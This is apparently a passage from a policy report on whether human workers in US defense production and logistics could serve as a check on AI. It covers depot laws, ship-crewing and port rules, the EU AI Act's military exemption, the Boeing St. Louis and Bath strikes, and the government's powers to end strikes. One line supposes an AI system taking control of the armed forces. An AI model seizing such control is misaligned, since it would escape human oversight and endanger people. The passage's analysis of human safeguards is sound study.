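The timing suggests that automation explains little of China's lead in shipbuilding. A second HK01 article, *中國靠成本和規模超越日韓成為世上最會造船國家*, puts China's average share of new orders at 16 percent in 2001 to 2005 and 56 percent in 2021 to 2025. Over most of that period, yards used robots only for simple, repeated work. According to Zhao, the AI tools of 2014 to 2022 could each do only one task and worked poorly when ships differed from one another.

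The article attributes China's shipbuilding advantage to scale. China has the world's largest steel industry, and makers of equipment, machinery and paint have settled around its yards. Building the same design many times makes each ship faster and cheaper to build than the last. American yards build only a few submarines and destroyers a year, so they get little of this benefit however many robots they buy.

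Better organization has also sped up shipbuilding. Jiangnan and its neighbor have cut the time to build a gas carrier from more than 30 months to 16–18. A production manager at Jiangnan attributes this to more precise joining and moving of hull blocks, which lets several areas of the yard work at once. Robots may help with the precision, but he was describing a change in the order of the work.

Cheap labor was essential to the rise of China's shipyards. For decades the yards drew young workers from the countryside, but China's working-age population began to fall in 2013 and wages are rising. Neither HK01 article gives wage figures, so the effect of wages on cost cannot be separated from the effect of scale. In June 2026, journalists at a Tianjin yard belonging to the Dalian shipbuilding group wrote that somebody still has to cut, weld and lift the steel plates (Xinhua's *做一天同事*).

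### Munitions plants

Much less is public about Chinese munitions plants. China appears to publish nothing like the American audit that gave monthly output for each shell plant. Norinco advertises its drone's payload, range and loading time, but coverage of the drone does not describe the robots or staff in the company's arms factories. Filling shells is dangerous and repetitive, so Chinese plants have the same reasons to automate as the one in Camden, but they may also have less trouble finding workers. High shell output alone would therefore not show whether a plant relied on automation or a large workforce.

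The crop-spraying drone that dropped ammunition for the 83rd Group Army did not have to come from an arms factory, because civilian companies already made such drones in large numbers for farmers. This suggests that, for this kind of equipment, the size of China's civilian industry probably matters more than the number of robots in its arms plants.

The secrecy would make it even harder to check an agreement to keep people in arms production, because American inspectors would have no earlier staffing figures for the Chinese filling lines to compare with what they saw.

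## Laws and strikes that keep people in the chain, and the exemptions for defense

American law already reserves some military work for particular people. Congress wrote these rules to protect readiness and jobs, long before anyone proposed human workers as a safeguard against AI. Whether the rules would hold back automation depends on their wording and on whether the workers they protect can stop work.

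### The depot laws

Two sections of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, control who does the military's depot repair work.

Section 2464, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, requires the Pentagon to maintain repair capabilities that the government owns and operates, "including Government personnel". Congress wanted a "ready and controlled source of technical competence" for wars and other emergencies. The defense secretary identifies the capabilities that war plans depend on and must give government depots enough peacetime work to maintain them. The secretary may contract that work out only after finding that national defense no longer requires the government to do it, and the waiver takes effect only after Congress has been in session for 30 days.

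Section 2466 of the U.S. Code, *Limitations on the performance of depot-level maintenance of materiel*, lets each armed service spend at most 50 percent of its yearly depot funds on contractors. The rest must pay for work "by employees of the Department of Defense". The secretary of defense can waive the limit for a year on national security grounds, but must make the decision personally and give Congress the reasons. The secretary does not have to wait for Congress to respond.

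Neither section requires human labor as such. Section 2464 mentions government personnel but sets no number, so a depot full of government-owned robots and a small staff could comply. The law does protect human work somewhat by accident, because the secretary must report to Congress every two years on core repair capability, measured in direct labor hours. Suppose a depot must be able to do 1 million hours of engine work a year, the work of about 480 people. If robots took over 40 percent of it, the depot would appear to be 400,000 hours short, and the secretary would have to explain why. But planners could restate the requirement as 600,000 hours, which about 290 people could meet.

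The phrase "by employees" in section 2466 comes closer to requiring human workers, but the section does not set how much of the employees' half must go to wages. A service could spend most of that half on parts and power for machines that a few employees run.

Other sections of the same chapter favor automation. One sets a minimum level of capital investment at certain depots, and another forbids the Pentagon to manage depot employees by fixed headcounts. Congress explained in a 1994 finding that depot employees should be managed according to the amount of work the forces need. Under that principle, a depot whose robots reduced the work would need fewer people.

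The laws also don't cover most of the supply chain. The U.S. Code's *Contracting for Performance of Civilian Commercial or Industrial Type Functions* (2024) defines depot work as overhauling, upgrading or rebuilding equipment, which leaves out filling shells, building submarines and driving cargo to the front. Section 2464 also excludes nuclear aircraft carriers, secret programs, and commercial products that the military buys with no more than minor changes. The last exclusion could cover many of the cheap drones and driverless-truck kits that the Pentagon now hopes to buy from civilian firms. Attritable machines would need little depot work anyway, since units would replace them instead of rebuilding them.

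Contractors can receive no more than half of the depot budget, but PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §2474* explains that work by nonfederal staff in official depot partnerships does not count toward that limit. A robotics firm could therefore run a welding cell at an Army depot under such a partnership, and the Army could still spend half of its depot budget on other companies.

The Pentagon must also hold a competition that compares costs before it gives its civilian employees' work to a contractor. The employees keep the work unless the contractor would save at least 10 percent of personnel costs or $10 million, whichever is less. Managers can't avoid the competition by modernizing the work and calling it something new. But the rule doesn't apply when a manager replaces a mechanic with a government-owned robot, because no contractor takes over the work.

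Laws protecting the government's share of the work did not prevent cuts to its workforce. By September 2025 the Pentagon had cut more than 60,000 civilian jobs, about 7.5 percent of the total, according to *Department of Defense*, an issue paper from the American Federation of Government Employees. The paper does not give the number of depot jobs cut.

The government's mechanics also need manufacturers' manuals and software to repair modern weapons, and AFGE complains that some contracts prevent them from fixing equipment themselves. Congress dropped a "right to repair" from the annual defense authorization act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, but both chambers put similar versions in their 2027 bills (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). A right to repair might do more for human mechanics than the 50 percent limit does, because depot workers who cannot open the software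 depend on the company that controls it. Workers at the Mesquite shell plant had the same trouble with the Turkish supplier's passwords.

### Civilian rules that require a person

The oldest of these rules cover ships. Federal law requires a seagoing merchant ship of 1,000 gross tons or more to carry a licensed master and, on all but short voyages, three licensed mates. The Coast Guard sets the rest of the required crew, and the ship may not sail without them. These rules do not apply to "public vessels", which are ships that the government owns or charters without a crew and does not use commercially. The Marines' uncrewed cargo boat and the Navy's medium uncrewed ships therefore need no exemption.

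Private ships that carry military cargo under ordinary charters must follow the crewing law. A 1904 law strengthens this requirement by generally requiring military supplies to travel on American ships, which must meet American crewing rules. But another law requires the agencies that enforce navigation and inspection laws to waive them when the defense secretary says military operations would otherwise suffer immediate harm. That waiver probably extends to crews, which would let the Pentagon use uncrewed private ships in emergencies, when a human crew might matter most.

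Port workers won their protection by contract. The agreement between the International Longshoremen's Association and employers on the East and Gulf coasts, which runs to 2030, bars fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery "devoid of human interaction". It would still allow a crane that someone steers from an office. The contract binds only the employers who signed it, so the Army could automate a terminal it ran with its own staff.

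When the union struck for three days in October 2024, it promised that its members would keep handling military cargo. These workers, who have the best-known limit on automation in the United States, chose not to use their power over military supply. The promise was patriotic and probably also shrewd, since delaying ammunition would have given the government a reason to intervene.

The main proposals for trucks have come from California, where the legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Such a law would probably not have bound Army trucks, because in 1920 the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not require a federal postal driver to get a state license. Federal trucking rules make similar exceptions, including one that lets service members drive military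 trucks without a commercial license. A private company hauling shells for the Army would have had a weaker claim to immunity.

The clearest general exemption is in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organization uses them, so the exemption covers arms companies as well as armies. The word "exclusively" narrows it slightly, since warehouse software that ships both civilian parcels and military supplies would stay under the Act, at least for the parcels.

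The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover cargo drones or driverless supply trucks, though it would probably apply to a truck fitted with a gun.

| Rule | What people must do | Military's own equipment | Contractors doing military work |
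|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ship-crewing law | Serve aboard as master, mates and crew | Exempt | Covered, but the Pentagon can seek a waiver |
| East and Gulf coast port contract | Take some part in running each machine | Outside the contract if the military runs the terminal | Covered if the employer signed |
| California truck bills (vetoed) | Ride in heavy driverless trucks | Probably immune | Probably covered |
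| EU AI Act | Oversee high-risk AI | Exempt if the use is exclusively military | Exempt on the same terms |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Exercise judgment over the use of force | Weapons covered, unarmed supply machines excluded | Same |

Staffing laws cover private firms more often than they cover the armed forces. Private firms make shells and submarines, so a civilian staffing law could apply to them unless legislators added a defense exemption.

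### The rules a signature can remove

At an Army conference in October 2026, Hegseth asked officials to find regulations that slowed adoption of new technology and that the Pentagon could change without Congress. Primary Ignition, a site for investors, quotes him as saying, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away". According to ExecutiveGov, he also wanted fewer barriers to new contractors and mass production of cheap autonomous systems. He does not seem to have mentioned depot staffing or supply work, and no list of rules appears to have become public by early December.

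ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that Hegseth signed on 28 September, about two weeks before the conference, to speed up the approval of defenses against drones. Under the order, lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of getting the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review unless something important has changed. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.

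Such an order makes it harder for officials to hold up a system by withholding approval, though it removes nobody from a factory or a truck. China's supply quotas had a similar effect on the officers who used to approve small orders. If Hegseth extended the approach to cargo drones, some human checks would weaken before any machine replaced a worker.

The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite their own directive on autonomous weapons, but they cannot repeal the depot laws or the ship-crewing law. Section 2466 does let Hegseth lift its limit on contractors for a year by signing a waiver and notifying Congress. The larger changes he wants for the Autonomous Warfare Command may need legislation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, because the proposed command would have its own budget and buying powers.

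Statutes also protect workers only if the executive branch obeys them. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that the administration has denied that Congress can limit its power through some recent defense provisions, or has refused outright to follow them. The article is an opinion piece, and its opening examples do not include the depot laws. Still, a future rule requiring human workers would face the same problem if the president regarded it as an intrusion on national security.

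### Fifteen weeks in St. Louis

On 4 August 2025, about 3,200 members of the International Association of Machinists went on strike at Boeing's defense plants around St. Louis. American Machinist's *Boeing Defense Workers Approve Five-Year Deal* (2025) lists F-15 and F/A-18 fighters and several missiles among the plants' products. The workers approved a contract on 13 November, and production resumed on 17 November. By then, at 40 hours a week each, they had withheld about 1.9 million hours of labor.

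The Boeing strike in St. Louis halted production of the F-15EX, the newest version of the F-15, from 4 August to 17 November, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *F-15EX Production Rebounds, Deliveries Continue*. The Air Force received one aircraft on 19 August, according to Air Data News' *US Air Force resumes F-15EX Eagle II deliveries after strike disruption*, and the next in November. The August jet was presumably almost finished when the strike began. Suntrup's *Boeing strike slows fighter jet production in St. Louis, general says* reported that Boeing had delivered six of the 12 jets in the second batch by October, so the strike delayed at most six jets from that batch.

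Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that output of JDAMs, the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones, remained steady during the strike. Defense-Aerospace's *Boeing Defense Posts Positive Q3 Results Despite St. Louis Labor Stoppage* finds this plausible because the JDAM shop mostly assembles kits and does no heavy structural work. Ortberg had reason to reassure customers, and no outside count confirms his claim. If he was right, the skilled workers' strike stopped a product that the Air Force would need over the coming years, but not the bomb kits, which it might use up within weeks of a war.

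In September Boeing began hiring permanent replacements. Breaking Defense's *Amid strike, Boeing taking rare step of hiring permanent replacements* (2025) quotes a company vice president as saying that the first hiring event drew hundreds of qualified applicants. Since 1938, American law has generally allowed employers to permanently replace workers who strike over pay. But according to the Air Force, the fighter line stayed shut until the strikers came back about two months later. Boeing may not have hired enough people, or the new mechanics may have needed more time to learn the work. The threat of replacement probably did more to frighten strikers than the new hires did to help production.

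The contract that ended the Boeing machinists' strike in St. Louis raised average wages by 24 percent over five years and paid a $6,000 bonus, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Union Accepts Contract Offer, Ending 102-Day Strike* (2025). The workers had rejected four earlier offers. They approved this one with 68 percent of the vote, according to Rivas's *Boeing strike in St. Louis ends after union approves new contract* (2025). Boeing took the strikers back although it had recruited replacements, according to Particle's *Boeing Machinists Ratify 5-Year Deal, Ending 3-Month St. Louis Strike*. The contract did not include the retirement plan the strikers wanted, and none of its reported terms limits automation.

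Boeing could afford to wait out the strike. Revenue in its defense and space business rose 25 percent to $6.9 billion in the third quarter, even though the strike lasted for most of it, according to Manufacturing Dive. The company called the strike's financial effect "immaterial", and National Security Journal quotes a union member who admitted that Boeing had outlasted tired workers. A strike can hurt a military customer long before it hurts the supplier, because the supplier has other plants and is paid on many contracts at once.

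Politicians mostly put pressure on Boeing. A bipartisan group of 17 members of the House Armed Services Committee urged the company to negotiate and not to hire replacements, according to National Security Journal. *Hawley Urges Boeing to Negotiate with Missouri Workers on Strike* (2025), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, reports that the Missouri Republican also called for good-faith bargaining. The strikers got this support in a dispute about pay, and nobody questioned what the aircraft were for. Workers who stopped a production line because they distrusted the orders behind it could not count on as much sympathy.

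### Nine weeks in Bath

In June 2020 about 4,300 production workers in the Machinists union struck at Bath Iron Works, General Dynamics' destroyer yard in Maine, shutting down much of it. They stayed out for 63 days and withheld about 1.5 million hours of labor.

The strikers' main complaint was that the company wanted more freedom to bring in outside contractors. The yard kept some work going with salaried staff and contractors, so the strike slowed construction but did not stop it entirely. The settlement gave raises of 3 percent a year for three years and largely preserved the existing limits on contracting out. The dispute was not mainly about machines, and the settlement is not known for limiting their use.

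The output lost to the strike is hard to measure because each ship takes years to build. Bath said it was already about six months behind schedule when the strike began. The Navy had already been receiving fewer destroyers than planned, so its delivery figures do not show how much delay the strike caused. Still, nine weeks without most of the workforce must have delayed the ships under construction.

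Bath is the more encouraging case for workers' power over automation, because a limit on contractors can also slow the move of work to automated suppliers. For example, HII's plan to buy steel structures from robotics firms could conflict with a contract that has strong rules on outside work. But such a contract would not stop a yard from installing its own robots.

### How the government can end a stoppage

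The government's main power to halt a strike in private industry comes from the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. The president appoints a board of inquiry, and after it reports, the attorney general can ask a federal court to halt the strike. The judge must find that the strike affects a substantial part of an industry and would endanger national health or safety. The order can last about 80 days, and near the end the workers vote on the employer's last offer. If they reject it, they may strike again.

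President Truman used the procedure in 1948 in a dispute at the Oak Ridge atomic laboratory, and President George W. Bush used it in 2002 to reopen West Coast ports where employers had locked out the dockworkers. The government obtained no injunction against the Boeing strikers, although their strike lasted longer than an injunction could have. Officials may have doubted that a strike at one company's plants met the legal test, or decided that delays to fighter jets did not justify the political damage.

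The government's other powers to keep defense production running during a strike are limited. The Defense Production Act lets it put its orders ahead of a factory's other orders and compel a firm to accept them, but the act expressly excludes employment contracts. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the steel mills to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so. The government can also replace strikers with soldiers, as President Nixon did when he sent troops to sort mail in New York during the 1970 postal strike. Soldiers could learn that job quickly, but they could not have taken over a submarine welder's work as easily.

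The government has far more power over its own employees. Federal workers commit a crime if they strike, and in 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who had walked out. Soldiers who refuse to work face military justice.

| Workers | May they strike? | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of private arms plants and shipyards | Yes | Seek a court order of about 80 days |
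| Dockworkers at commercial ports | Yes, though the East Coast union exempts military cargo | Same |
| Civilian employees of depots and public shipyards | No | Dismiss or prosecute them |
| Civilian federal crews of the Navy's supply ships | No | Same |
| Soldiers, sailors and Marines | No | Punish them under military law |

The argument about human chokepoints has a weakness, because the workers whose jobs are reserved by law are not the ones who can strike. The depot laws reserve work for federal employees, who cannot legally strike. Workers at Boeing or Electric Boat can, but no federal law reserves their jobs for people.

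An illegal strike can still halt work. The air traffic controllers' strike disrupted flights, and an employment statute would hardly deter a mechanic if an AI system had taken control of the armed forces. But people who have never organized a stoppage and expect to be fired for trying would probably find it harder to organize one in a crisis. Trump's executive order of March 2025 added to this difficulty by ending collective bargaining for most of the Pentagon's civilian employees.

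### Exempted or protected

One view is that defense will be the first exemption from any law requiring human workers. The EU's AI Act and the American ship-crewing law both support this view. So does the White House's objection in 2025 that a House proposal to restore bargaining rights would undermine the president's authority to carry out national security policy. Government Executive's *House strips its own provision protecting Defense civilians’ union rights from NDAA* (2025) reported that House leaders then removed the proposal from the final defense bill, although several Republicans had backed it.

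The contrary view is that unions and Congress have protected defense jobs better than most civilian ones. Few American factories have a law that reserves half of a budget for their own employees. Congress passed a repeal of section 2466 in 1996 and canceled it the next year, while raising the contractors' limit from 40 to 50 percent. It rewrote section 2464 at the end of 2011 and retroactively restored the old version about a year later. The defense law for fiscal year 2026 bars the Pentagon from closing or idling the Army's own depots, arsenals and ammunition plants.

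The House was still defending those jobs in 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a proposal to bar the Army from cutting a depot's workload by more than 10 percent without telling Congress how it planned to send the depot other work. According to AFGE, the House voted 254 to 175 against an amendment asking for options to cut 200,000 civilian jobs. Forty-three Republicans voted against it. The House bill would also restore bargaining rights, but the Senate had not passed its own version before the November elections.

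Both views have good evidence because they concern different things. Congress protects the places where defense work is done and the government's share of that work, since depots and arsenals employ voters in particular districts. It has shown much less interest in whether people or machines do the work. The 2027 House proposal follows this pattern by limiting cuts to a depot's workload. The Army could bring in robots and shrink the workforce while keeping the workload constant.

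Civilian rules that require a person usually exempt the military's own equipment. Contractors are exempted less consistently, so a general staffing law might cover shell plants and shipyards if its supporters could keep out a defense exemption. That would be hard during a shell shortage like the one after 2022, when the Army would probably have resisted any rule that seemed likely to slow production.

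Amending the depot laws would be easier than writing new ones, because they already have defenders in both parties. Congress could require each depot to keep a set number of mechanics who can do its core repairs without robots, and have inspectors watch them do it every year. The Pentagon would have its own reason to accept this, since the armed forces might need those skills after a cyberattack. The mechanics would still have no legal right to strike, and Congress has been far less willing to give federal employees that right than to reserve work for them.
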